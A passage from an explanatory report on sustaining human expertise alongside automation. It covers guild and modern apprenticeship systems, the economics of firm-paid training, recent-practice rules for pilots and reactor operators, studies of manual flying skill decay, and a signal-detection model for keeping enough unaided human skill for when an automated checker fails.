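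There is less evidence on prices. Ogilvie says that guilds used their exclusive rights to charge more than they could have in open competition, but few records allow a direct comparison. One exception again involves the butchers of 's-Hertogenbosch. In 1770 the town let in outside butchers after the commander of the local garrison complained that his soldiers were paying too much for meat. The newcomers charged less, and the guild said their meat was worse. The guild got its privileges back on condition that its members kept their prices down.

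That case appears in *Access to the Trade* (Prak, Crowston and colleagues, 2020), which mostly contradicts Ogilvie. The paper uses records of more than 100,000 masters in 27 European towns and 450,000 apprentices in 21. Guilds varied widely, but most masters and apprentices were either immigrants or locals with no family connection to the guild. Larger towns were especially open. Sons also follow their fathers into a trade where no guild requires it. In industrial Lancashire, more than 60 percent of textile workers had the same trade as their fathers.

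The two sets of figures differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. In Ogilvie's sample of 499 guilds, only 37 percent of members were masters' sons. But membership records cannot show how many people a guild turned away or deterred with its fees, or whether its members could do the work. Prak and colleagues have shown that many guilds were open to male outsiders, but that does not show that guilds trained people well or in sufficient numbers.

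### How knowledge spread

A trade can survive without its members learning about each other's improvements. De la Croix and colleagues built a mathematical model of how institutions affect this. Teaching takes effort, and nobody can specify in a contract exactly what a master must pass on, so he may neglect his apprentice unless somebody holds him to the agreement. The model compares four possibilities:

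- In the family, nobody enforces agreements with outsiders, so children learn only from their parents.
- In the clan, members of an extended family trust and discipline each other, so a boy can also learn from his uncles.
- In the guild, the masters of a trade enforce training agreements between people who are not related, but they also limit the number of apprentices.
- In the market, courts enforce the agreements and nobody limits apprentice numbers.

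An apprentice who learns from several masters can adopt the best method he sees. Uncles who learned from the same grandfather probably all use the same method, so an apprentice gains little from working with more than one of them. Knowledge therefore spreads faster under guilds than under clans, and fastest in the market. The model treats the supply of new inventions as the same in all four cases.

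The historical part of the argument is less certain. De la Croix and colleagues contrast European guilds with Chinese clans, and cite an estimate that relatives trained only 7 to 28 percent of apprentices in seventeenth-century London. Ogilvie replies that little is known about how Chinese clans restricted entry, and cites a 1928 study in which only one of 42 Beijing guilds limited entry to the sons and brothers of members.

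On the wider dispute, de la Croix and colleagues conclude that some studies support Epstein and others do not, because guilds differed so much between centuries, towns and trades. Their model leaves room for both views, since the same masters who helped by enforcing training agreements also did harm by restricting entry.

### The German dual system

Germany has kept apprenticeship but given employers less control over it. In the dual system, a trainee works in a firm and attends a vocational school, usually for one or two days a week. Training takes between two and three and a half years, depending on the occupation. The Vocational Training Act sets most of the rules, with a parallel law for the crafts, and the chambers apply them. Businesses have to belong to the chamber for their trade and contribute to its costs. The system works as follows:

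1. A firm must be fit to train. It needs suitable premises and enough skilled staff for the number of trainees. The person in charge of the training must know both the occupation and how to teach it. Trainers commonly prove their teaching ability by passing a separate examination.
2. The firm and the trainee sign a contract, and the firm sends it to the chamber. The chamber registers the contract only if it meets the legal requirements and the firm is fit to train. A trainee whose contract is not on the register cannot normally take the final examination.
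3. The chamber's advisers monitor the training. They can inspect the workplace and ask for documents, and they also advise firms and trainees.
4. A board of at least three people examines the trainee. It has equal numbers of employers' and employees' representatives and at least one vocational school teacher.
5. If the chamber finds a fault that the firm can correct, it sets a deadline. If the firm misses the deadline or the trainee is in danger, the chamber reports the firm to the responsible state authority, which can ban it from training. The chamber can also strike the contract from the register.

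The requirement for enough skilled staff benefits training as a guild's limit on apprentices could, but it does not cap the number of people entering the trade, because a firm that wants more trainees can hire more skilled workers. The masters of Rouen could admit each other's untrained sons, whereas a German employer has to persuade a board on which employees have as many seats as employers.

The chambers cannot make a firm train anyone. According to Germany's Federal Institute for Vocational Education and Training, about 19 percent of establishments had trainees in 2022. Firms and trainees signed about 486,700 new contracts in the year to September 2024, 0.5 percent fewer than the year before. About 69,400 places were still vacant at the end of that period, so part of the difficulty was matching firms with applicants.

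De la Croix and colleagues note that the dual system is widely credited with keeping youth unemployment low, although fewer Germans than Americans go on to higher education. That comparison does not separate the effect of the chambers from that of the schools or the German economy.

### Why firms pay for training

The sociologist Wolfgang Streeck argued in 1989 that skills are a collective good and that firms left to themselves train too few people, because other firms can poach the workers they train. Schools cannot make up the shortage, because people learn many skills only at work. In Streeck's view, firms need pressure from laws, unions and employers' associations to train more people than they think they need.

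German firms spend their own money on training apprentices. In the federal institute's survey for 2017/18, a trainee cost a firm an average of €20,855 a year and did work worth €14,377, leaving a net cost of €6,478. Trainees can leave once they qualify, because German law does not let firms bind them to stay.

The trainee's work covered more than two thirds of the cost, which makes the system vulnerable to AI. If AI took over a third of that work and the other costs stayed the same, the net cost would rise to about €11,300. The chambers would still examine every trainee, but firms might offer fewer places.

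It is puzzling that firms accept any net cost for training if, as Becker argued, competitors can bid away anyone with general skills. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke offered an answer in *Why Do Firms Train?* (1998). The firm that trains people learns how good they are, while other employers can only guess.

An invented example shows how this makes training profitable. A firm trains 100 people, of whom 50 become worth €50,000 a year to any employer and 50 become worth €30,000. The firm lets the weaker half go, and 10 of the stronger ones leave for personal reasons. Competitors cannot tell which leavers are the stronger ones, so they offer all of them the average value, about €33,300 a year. The firm can keep the other 40 strong workers by matching that offer, and it earns about €16,700 a year on each.

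Suppose everyone would have been worth half as much without training. Competitors would have offered about €16,700, and the firm would have earned about €8,300 on each worker it kept. Training doubles the firm's profit on each worker it keeps, even though the skills are just as useful elsewhere.

The result depends on how many people leave. If 25 of the strong workers left instead of 10, competitors would think better of the leavers and offer about €36,700. The firm would keep fewer workers and earn less on each. Acemoglu and Pischke concluded that an economy could settle into a pattern where people rarely change jobs and firms train a lot, or one where people change jobs often and firms train little.

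A test of the theory compared German men who left their training firms for military service with apprentices who stayed. Because military service explained why the men had left, other employers had no reason to suspect that their firms had not wanted them. The men who left later earned more than those who stayed, as the theory predicts. If their skills had been useful only at the firm that taught them, they should have earned less.

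The chambers' examinations may weaken this incentive, because a good certificate helps competitors identify skilled people. The examinations also make training more valuable to the trainee, who may then accept lower pay while learning. Which effect is larger probably varies by occupation.

### Charging firms that do not train

A training levy makes employers contribute whether or not they train anyone. Employers in the German construction industry pay into a joint fund that refunds part of the training cost to firms with trainees. Britain introduced an apprenticeship levy across the whole economy in April 2017. Employers pay 0.5 percent of the part of their annual pay bill above £3 million. In England they could spend the money on training and assessing apprentices but not on apprentices' wages, and under the original rules they lost any money they did not spend within two years.

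The number of people starting apprenticeships in England fell from 494,900 in 2016/17 to 375,800 in 2017/18, the levy's first full year. In 2023/24 it was 339,600. The levy was only one cause of the fall. At about the same time, the government also tightened the requirements for apprenticeships and made smaller employers pay part of the training cost.

Higher-level apprenticeships, roughly equivalent to university study, also grew from about 7 percent of starts in 2016/17 to more than a third in 2023/24. Many large employers used their levy money to train existing staff, including managers. In January 2026 the government restricted funding for new master's-level apprenticeships largely to people under 22.

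Employers had responded sensibly to rules that made them spend the money on apprenticeships or lose it, but did not require them to spend it on beginners. Because the levy did not cover wages, employers also bore much of the cost of employing someone who could not yet do the job. A levy intended to renew a pool of experts would have to reserve money for new entrants and pay for some of the time when they produce little.

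## Recent-practice rules for airline pilots and reactor operators

Training brings new people into an occupation, but they can lose their skills if machines do most of the work. Airlines and nuclear power plants have relied on automation for decades. Their regulators use recent-practice rules, which suspend or restrict a licence unless its holder has recently done a set amount of the work. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets these rules for airline pilots, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets them for reactor operators.

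### Three landings in 90 days

Under 14 CFR 121.439, an airline may use a pilot only if he or she has made at least three takeoffs and landings in the type of aircraft to be flown within the past 90 days. These can take place in an approved simulator. The rule is described here as in force in July 2026, based on *Pilot qualification* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of its regulations.

A pilot who doesn't meet the recent-practice requirement must make three takeoffs and landings supervised by a check pilot, who is authorized to test other pilots. One takeoff must include a simulated engine failure, and one landing must follow an instrument approach in the poorest conditions the airline may accept. The check pilot then certifies that the pilot is proficient, or asks for more manoeuvres first. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* reports that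 relief pilots, who take over on long international flights while their colleagues rest, routinely use a simulator to keep their landings up to date. Many domestic pilots had to do the same during the pandemic.

The rule measures how recently a pilot has taken off and landed, regardless of how much of the flight the pilot flew by hand. The autopilot can fly from soon after takeoff until shortly before touchdown, and the landing still counts. A computer can also work out the aircraft's position and steer it along the route, so the pilot may get no practice at navigating without it.

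A similar rule for smaller commercial operators, 14 CFR 135.247 (eCFR, *Pilot qualifications*), is slightly stricter. It requires a captain carrying passengers to have made the takeoffs and landings as "sole manipulator of the flight controls", wording that the airline rule does not include. Airline pilots must also pass regular training and checks, so the landing count is not the only safeguard.

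### Shifts, drills and tests for reactor operators

10 CFR 55.53 requires an operator at a US power reactor to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter (eCFR, *Licenses*, as of August 2026). That is 56 or 60 hours, about a tenth of a full-time job. Full-time operators will easily exceed this, so the rule probably matters most for licence holders who have moved into training or management.

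Reactor operators who do not meet the recent-practice requirement must complete 40 hours of shift work under the direction of a licensed colleague before they can return to duty. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and the shift handover procedures. A plant representative certifies that the operator has done this.

An operator could meet the quota by watching a plant that runs smoothly on every shift. As Bainbridge pointed out, this would do little to prepare anyone for the day when the automatic controls fail. A companion rule, 10 CFR 55.59, therefore requires operators to practise and take tests as well:

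- Every operator must pass an operating test each year, and a written examination in each training cycle of up to two years.
- The standard training programme lists 27 control tasks and faults. Operators must practise 12 of them every year, including starting up the reactor and responding to a loss of coolant or electrical power.
- They must practise the other 15 every two years. One of these is the malfunction of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction.
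- Operators can practise on a simulator the tasks they have not carried out at the plant.

An operator may therefore rehearse a serious leak every year without ever facing a real one. The airline landing rule does not require pilots to rehearse emergencies, although they practise some in their other training.

The reactor rules have gaps too. Senior operators, who supervise the others, get credit for directing a task that someone else performs, so their own skill at the controls may decline somewhat. A plant can also replace the standard list with its own programme if the NRC approves.

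The plants usually give the tests themselves. Earlier rules, described in a Federal Register (1994) notice, also required each operator to pass tests conducted by the NRC during the six-year licence term. The current rules allow but do not require the NRC to give the tests.

The rules for reactor operators may change. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations within 18 months, and Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported in March that the agency was on schedule to meet the 23 November deadline. In July the NRC proposed broad changes to reactor licensing. Power Magazine's list of the affected parts of the regulations does not include the part on operators' licences, but this was one of more than 20 proposals, and another may affect that part.

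### Which flying skills fade

Researchers have studied how automation affects pilots' performance when the automated tools are switched off. In a 1971 experiment, pilots who had learned to fly on instruments could still read the instruments and handle the controls well after a four-month break. But they had become much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognizing abnormal situations.

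Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, investigated whether automation has a similar effect on pilots who fly regularly. In a simulator, they tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, who averaged about 17,800 hours of flying experience. Only two said they ever practised with the autopilot off and without the flight director, a display that shows pilots which control movements to make.

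The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand reasonably well. They strayed more than 10 knots from 7 of 48 assigned speeds while descending towards the airport without either aid, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot. The difference was not statistically significant.

The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight computer and dealing with faulty instruments. The researchers had secretly disabled the warnings that normally alert pilots to such faults.

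| Task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Fly to a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude on the approach | 3 of 16 |
| Find the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the correct heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 |
| Hold altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 |
| Hold heading with a faulty heading indicator | 6 of 16 |
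| Avoid a stall warning when all airspeed readings are wrong | 15 of 16 |

Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong with the instruments. Many then failed to compare the faulty instrument with a working one, or worked out the problem too late. The airspeed failure was especially hard because no instrument gave a correct speed.

Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots could keep these skills by closely following what the computer does, but they doubt that people can concentrate for long on a system that seldom fails. More practice may not be enough either, since the seven pilots who said their airlines' training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings handled the failures no better than the rest. The researchers suspect that such training repeats a few familiar faults.

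### How much recent practice matters

Many pilots make far more than the required three landings in 90 days, even those whose skills have weakened. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) tested 126 randomly selected pilots from one European airline. Each flew a simulated approach to Munich in gusty wind and low cloud, without the autopilot or flight director. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience or time since flight school.

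*Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) describes the same pilots in more detail. In the previous 30 days, the short-haul pilots had averaged about 16 landings each, the long-haul captains 3.5 and the long-haul first officers 2.4. At those rates, the long-haul pilots would make about 7 to 10 landings in 90 days, at least twice the US minimum. The long-haul captains had about 15,000 hours of experience, more than four times as much as the short-haul first officers.

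Practice may not explain the whole difference, because the long-haul pilots flew the Airbus A340 instead of the A320. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but the researchers accept that the aircraft may have affected the results.

Pilots who land often may still do little flying by hand. Ebbatson (2009) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots at a British low-fare airline for a doctoral thesis, *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*. They had flown an average of 25 flights in the previous month but only three extended manual approaches, in which the pilot switches off the autopilot by about the start of the final approach.

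The pilots took the test in a simulator just after passing their annual licence check. They had to make an approach with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle, then abandon the landing. An examiner rated 22 percent of them as tolerable but notably weaker than the airline wanted. The licence check had confirmed that all the pilots met the minimum standard, but not which of them needed more practice.

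Ebbatson found that pilots who had made more manual approaches in the past month kept a steadier airspeed, even after he allowed for their total flying hours. Total hours alone were not significantly related to performance. He examined dozens of measures, so some of the links he found between practice and skill may be due to chance.

A smaller study, *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), tested 30 airline pilots on five basic instrument manoeuvres flown without automation. Their performance fell below the standard for an airline pilot's licence.

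These results seem to conflict with Casner's finding that pilots retain their manual control skills well, perhaps because the studies measured different things. Casner and colleagues counted large errors, such as missing an altitude by more than 300 feet, whereas Haslbeck and Ebbatson measured small deviations that a safe pilot might still make. Pilots may become less precise without becoming dangerous. Casner's sample was also small, and he and his colleagues agree that the pilots were somewhat rusty.

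None of these researchers followed pilots over time to see whether their skills declined. Casner's study had no comparison group with less exposure to automation, and the other studies compared pilots whose jobs and habits already differed. All the tests took place in simulators, where pilots may do better than in a real emergency. The evidence that recent practice helps is fairly consistent, but it does not show whether the US landing rule maintains skill. If the findings of the 1971 experiment and Casner's study are right, the rule mainly counts the kind of practice pilots need least.

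### The FAA's advice and what followed

In January 2013 the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a safety alert, encouraged airlines to promote manual flying after an analysis of flight data found an increase in handling errors. NBAA (2013), an association for business aviation, summarized the advice as switching off the autopilot and flying by hand when the workload is low. In April the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued its own bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2013). The recommendations in both documents were voluntary.

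In July 2013, an Asiana Airlines jet crashed short of the runway at San Francisco. Members of Congress asked the inspector general of the Department of Transportation, who audits the FAA, to look into pilots' use of automation, which led to the report *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016). The FAA estimated that pilots used automation for 90 percent of flight time. Yet AIN's *DOT IG Stresses Manual Flying Skills, Pilot Monitoring* (2016) reported that the FAA had no adequate process for assessing how well pilots could monitor automated systems or fly by hand.

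The auditors also concluded that the FAA was poorly placed to find out how often pilots flew manually. Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that the regulator had responded to fading skills by encouraging practice, and three years later nobody was measuring how much practice took place. The inspector general called for new guidance and standards, according to Avionics Today's *FAA to Consider New Airline Pilot Training Requirements* (2016).

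The FAA responded mostly with more advice. In a second safety alert in May 2017, it urged airlines to encourage manual flying in training and on ordinary flights (Werfelman, 2017, *Maintaining Manual Skills*). It also wanted airlines to reinforce the subject in proficiency checks. In November 2022 it published an advisory circular on managing an aircraft's flight path, which is guidance and not a regulation. EASA revised its bulletin in June 2025, but its recommendations are still not mandatory (*Manual Flight Training and Operations*, 2025).

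Another FAA rule, 14 CFR 121.423, addresses part of the problem by requiring airline pilots to practise some flying by hand in a simulator. The FAA adopted it in 2013 and began to enforce it in 2019. The exercises include an instrument arrival and flight with unreliable airspeed readings, the failure that troubled nearly all of Casner's pilots. The rule does not cover manual flying on ordinary flights. The FAA has amended the landing rule three times since its 2013 alert, most recently in 2024, without adding any mention of manual flight.

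Better measurement should be possible, because airliners already record flight data. Ebbatson combined four measures from his simulator's data, such as how steadily a pilot held airspeed, and reproduced the examiner's division of pilots into stronger and weaker groups about 90 percent of the time. He suggested that airlines could apply the method to their routine flight records. He tested it only on the pilots whose results he used to build it, so it might be less accurate for other pilots.

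### Compared with Ostrom's principles

In Ostrom's terms, these rules address provision. Like the Philippine irrigators who owed a set number of days' labour, pilots and operators owe a set amount of practice. The boundaries are clear because only people with the right licence may do the work, and each reactor licence covers a single plant.

Pilots or operators who have practised too little lose the right to work, but they can regain it by completing a few supervised landings or shifts. This mild consequence resembles the light first penalties in Ostrom's cases, though it requires more practice instead of a fine. If a reactor operator fails a test, the NRC can require further training before the operator returns to duty.

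The state makes these rules, however, and the people they affect cannot change them as Valencia's irrigators could. Reactor operators have more flexibility than airline pilots in one respect, because each plant can design its training programme to suit its equipment.

Monitoring also works differently here than in most of the successful cases Ostrom studied, where guards answered to the users of the resource. Airlines and power plants largely test their own staff. They have a strong interest in avoiding accidents, but they also need enough people to fill the next shift, so they may be reluctant to fail a borderline employee. Nuclear plants have some protection against this, because the NRC can give the tests itself and the industry inspects its own members.

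State enforcement helps with the free-rider problem. Every US airline must meet the same minimum, so none can undercut its competitors by skipping the required practice. Airlines cannot fly without qualified pilots, and reactors cannot run without licensed operators, so employers will pay for simulators and supervised shifts. Most software companies could ignore a similar quota, because no law requires a licensed person to write or check their code.

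The reactor rules may also reduce poaching. An operator's licence ends when he or she leaves the job, and a competitor would have to obtain a new one for its own plant. That makes the training less useful to other employers, although much of the operator's knowledge would carry over. Pilots can more easily take their qualifications to another airline that flies the same aircraft.

Neither recent-practice rule requires employers to train beginners. The only reason airlines and power plants have to replace retirees is that the law requires qualified staff to do the work. If regulators allowed aircraft to fly with fewer pilots, airlines could employ fewer of them and still meet the landing rule.

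Opportunities to practise can also run short. Each flight has only one landing, and a long-haul crew with relief pilots shares it among more people. When one pilot takes the landing, the others lose that chance, so pilots compete for landings much as fishers in Alanya compete for the best spots. Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest letting long-haul pilots fly some short-haul routes, or switch between long-haul and short-haul flying more often. This would give them more landings without adding flights, but would leave short-haul pilots with fewer.

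## Calculating how much unaided skill to keep in reserve

A recent-practice rule sets how much people must practice, but not how much skill they must have as a result. In the same September 2026 paper in which they pointed out that the FAA had encouraged manual flying without measuring it, Li Gan and Eric Gan instead start with the share of errors that people must be able to catch on their own. They then calculate how much skill an organization needs to meet that target.

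The model applies where people and an automated checker look for errors in the same work. Sometimes the checker stops being useful, perhaps because it is offline or because the work has changed and it no longer detects the errors. People then have to find the errors without its help.

### How to measure detection

The hit rate is the share of faulty items that a person flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the same person flags. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, explain why both matter at airports. A screener who sends every bag for a search never misses a weapon, but also stops every harmless passenger.

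The sensitivity index, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", combines the two rates:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It converts 50 percent to 0, 90 percent to 1.282 and 5 percent to −1.645. A reviewer who catches half of the errors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the sound items therefore has a d' of 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. A reviewer who guesses has a d' of zero, because they flag errors and sound items equally often.

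The formula is based on the reviewer forming an impression of how suspicious each item is. Faulty items look more suspicious on average, but impressions vary, so some sound items look worse than some faulty ones. The index d' is the difference between the average impressions of faulty and sound items, divided by the standard deviation of the impressions.

Two equally good reviewers whose mistakes are independent can do better by averaging their impressions. The gap stays the same, but their random errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation shrinks by a factor of √2 and d' grows by the same factor. This doubles d' squared. The squared d' values of sources of unequal quality also add, as long as the better ones get more weight. Two reviewers who each have a d' of 1.5 have a joint d' of √(2.25 + 2.25) = 2.12. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the hit rate rises from 44 percent for one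 reviewer to 68 percent for the pair.

This lets Gan and Gan put people and machines on one scale:

d'² = 0.25 + human skill + the checker's contribution

The 0.25 is an assumption about what people could do with no training for the task. Skill is whatever training and practice add to that.

### Why a better checker can lead to less skill

Extra evidence helps less when there is already plenty of it. Suppose an untrained reviewer gains one unit of skill while the false-alarm rate stays at 5 percent. Working alone, the reviewer would catch 30 percent of errors instead of 13 percent. With a weak checker that contributes 2.25 units, the share of errors caught would rise from 47 to 59 percent, and with a strong checker that contributes 16, only from 99.1 to 99.4 percent. Training costs the same in all three cases, so an organization with a strong checker has less reason to pay for it.

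Skill is still valuable during interruptions. To see how the two effects balance, Gan and Gan simulated three organizations that differ only in the quality of their checkers. People lose 15 percent of their skill each period, and the organization can replace it through training or by leaving them some routine work as practice. The checker is unavailable 20 percent of the time. An interruption has only a 3 percent chance of starting after a period in which the checker works, but interruptions tend to last. Each organization minimizes its expected cost, which includes all the harm from missed errors.

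| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Skill | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These simulated outcomes show each organization after its checker has worked for a long time. The one with the strong checker has stopped practice entirely but kept a little training, because the first units of training maintain skill most efficiently. When its checker fails, its staff do only slightly better than untrained people, who would catch about 13 percent of errors. Rebuilding starts at once, so most of the difference between the organizations disappears within ten periods.

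The strong checker is still worth using. If all three organizations start with the same skill, expected cost per period is 1.835 with the weak checker and 0.701 with the strong one. Over the long run, the organization with the strong checker misses 8.8 percent of all errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weak checker. During interruptions, however, the organization with the strong checker misses more errors, 41.3 percent compared with 23.0 percent.

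In Gan and Gan's model, a better checker can displace human skill even if it fails just as often as before. This result depends on people and the checker examining the same work. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm whose less skilled workers are useful mainly as a replacement when the AI fails. If those workers cannot move to another employer, the firm has a reason to cut their skill only if a future AI fails less often, not if it just does better work when it functions.

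### Lowest expected cost or a minimum standard

If a regulator required every organization to be able to catch at least half of all errors whenever its checker failed, the simulated organizations with weak and intermediate checkers would already comply. The one with the strong checker would have to spend another 0.106 per period, about 15 percent of its total cost. It falls short even though it bears all the harm from its mistakes, because an unlikely interruption adds little to its average cost.

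Although a better checker lowers the organization's running costs, it makes the same minimum level of unaided skill more expensive to maintain. If the model's estimates are right, the extra spending exceeds the cost of the harm it prevents. The case for a minimum therefore depends on doubts about those estimates, or on harms that an average does not capture well.

This calculation may be unreliable because organizations seldom have enough experience of rare failures to estimate how often they happen. Errors may also become more common during an interruption, such as when a software update disables the checker and introduces new faults. An organization that assumed a constant error rate would then have too little skill in reserve. A minimum standard can be set without estimating how likely an interruption is, and it protects against each error equally well however many there are.

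Average uptime is a poor guide to how much unaided skill to keep in reserve, because it doesn't show how long each interruption lasts. Two checkers may each be unavailable 20 percent of the time, one for many short periods and the other for a few long ones. Training that takes months is of little use in a short interruption but may be very useful in a long one.

### How large the reserve has to be

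New training takes time to produce skilled people, so existing staff have to cover the start of an interruption. Gan and Gan give an example in which the organization needs a skill level of 1, people keep 90 percent of their skill from one period to the next, and new training first adds skill four periods after the interruption begins. The organization therefore has to make the present decision and the next three with the skill it already has.

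To have a skill level of 1 at the fourth decision, the organization must start with 1/0.9³ = 1.372. If it started with exactly 1, its skill would fall to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729. In general, if a share q of skill survives each period and new training first counts after L periods, the starting stock must be the required skill divided by q^(L − 1). With a delay of eight periods instead of four, the organization would need about 2.09.

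People already in training reduce the reserve needed. If they add 0.1 in each of the next three periods, they replace exactly the skill that staff lose, and a starting stock of 1 is enough. An employer that has closed its trainee scheme needs a larger reserve of experienced people. Training that starts only after the checker fails comes too late for the first few decisions.

The required skill itself follows from the detection target. Catching 90 percent of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent takes three steps:

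1. The necessary d' is 1.282 + 1.645 = 2.926 (the last digit reflects rounding).
2. Its square is 8.56.
3. Subtracting the 0.25 that untrained people would achieve leaves 8.31.

The organization with the intermediate checker has a skill level of 2.46 and would need 8.31, about 3.4 times as much. If it also faced the delay and skill loss in the four-period example, it would need a skill level of 8.31 × 1.372, or about 11.4, at the start of the interruption.

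### Ways to manage with less skill

Reviewers can accept more false alarms during an interruption. If the organization with the intermediate checker lets its false-alarm rate rise from 5 to 20 percent, its staff catch 78.9 percent of errors instead of 50.0 percent. The skill needed to catch 90 percent falls from 8.31 to 4.26. But staff must then recheck 200 of every 1,000 sound items instead of 50, without the checker's help, and they may not have enough oversight capacity to do so.

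A second automated checker can also take over part of the work. In the model, a backup checker that contributes 2.25 reduces the required skill from 8.31 to 6.06. This assumes that its mistakes are independent of the reviewers', but both may rely on the same wrong reference material. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly warns that AI systems that verify one another may share the same errors.

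If the work can wait, an organization can delay decisions or suspend the service until the checker is working again. It can also bring in outside experts if they can arrive in time. Any of these might reduce the necessary reserve to zero, so the model does not imply that people should do as much of the work as possible.

### Testing people with planted errors

An organization could measure its skill by planting known errors in already verified work. Reviewers would check some cases with the automated checker and others without it, and the organization would record hits and false alarms. In the simulated organization with the intermediate checker, d' is 1.645 without the checker and 2.993 with it. The checker's contribution is the difference between the squares of these values, 6.25.

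Gan and Gan would also test the checker alone. If its score is much higher than the improvement it brings to reviewers' scores, either it catches the same errors as the reviewers or they are not making full use of it. Repeated tests would show how fast skill fades, and training records would show how long beginners take to become competent. Gan and Gan suggest combining the tests with a minimum amount of unaided checking and a supervised return for reviewers who fall below it, as is done for reactor operators.

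One test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases estimates d' squared with a standard error of about 0.8. That is small enough to distinguish the 2.71 of the organization with the intermediate checker (including the 0.25) from the 8.56 it would need to catch 90 percent of errors, but too large to detect the 0.37 that its staff would lose in one period without practice.

Airports have used planted errors for years. Their X-ray systems insert images of weapons and bombs into pictures of passengers' bags and record whether the screener notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million such images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who spotted more of the inserted images also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security.

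About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, but only if the images were hard enough. A reliability of 0.7 means that 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. By the standard formula they use, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 images and reaching 0.9 about 390. Scores do have consequences in the European Union, which requires extra training for screeners who fall below a threshold.

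The airport's system recorded hits but not false alarms, so a screener could score higher by flagging more bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) also reports that the planted images sometimes look unrealistic. If reviewers learn to recognize planted errors, their scores will overstate how well they find real ones. A test also measures only the kinds of error somebody thought to plant.

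Speed needs a separate measure, because d' does not include it. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 students manage simulated air traffic with one of two automated aids. One highlighted aircraft that might collide, and the other moved those aircraft apart automatically. When the aids missed a conflict, students with the more automated aid took about 12 seconds longer to deal with it but resolved about as many conflicts. The sessions were too short for lost skill to explain the delay, which probably reflects reduced attention.

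### When the model may be wrong

A better checker does not always make human skill less valuable. If the limit on false alarms is very strict and the checker is weak, people and the checker together may catch so few errors that each additional piece of evidence from either one helps more than the piece before it. Gan and Gan show that this cannot happen if the false-alarm rate is above 2.28 percent or if the checker and an untrained person together catch at least half of the errors.

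The formula for d' assumes that impressions of faulty items vary as much as impressions of sound ones. But when Sterchi and colleagues tested 124 airport security officers, impressions of bags with prohibited items varied about twice as much as impressions of bags without them, perhaps because some items are much harder to spot than others. If the same were true of the organization with the intermediate checker, accepting 20 percent false alarms would raise its hit rate from 50 to about 66 percent, not 79. Gan and Gan recommend a different index when the variation is unequal.

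People may combine their own judgment with the checker's less well than the model assumes. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* describes an experiment with aids that were right 60, 85 or 96 percent of the time. The two better aids improved performance, but the more reliable an aid was, the further people fell short of making the best use of it. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* also found that people made poor use of an aid.

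In an online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), people gave AI predictions too little weight and put in less effort when the AI was confident. People's own skill may be worth more than the model implies if they underuse an AI checker, and less if they stop trying.

Some evidence suggests that skill and automated help can substitute for each other. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, an aid improved detection among novices but not among certified screeners. But the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance, and the experiment did not test whether employers with better aids train their staff less.

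The predicted loss of skill might also be small if training can cheaply replace lost practice, or if the skill hardly fades. For example, the airline pilots Casner studied could still control an aircraft by hand reasonably well. Gan and Gan propose giving a checker to teams in random order and regularly testing everyone without it, which would show whether better checking reduces unaided performance.

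### Reserves in a shared pool

The model covers one organization at a time, but its formulas can also account for trained people leaving for other employers. If 5 percent of the remaining skill in the four-period example left with them each period, the survival rate would fall from 0.90 to 0.855, and the starting stock would have to rise from 1.372 to 1.6. Poaching therefore makes a reserve more expensive for the firm that pays for it, even though the people who leave remain in the profession's expert pool.

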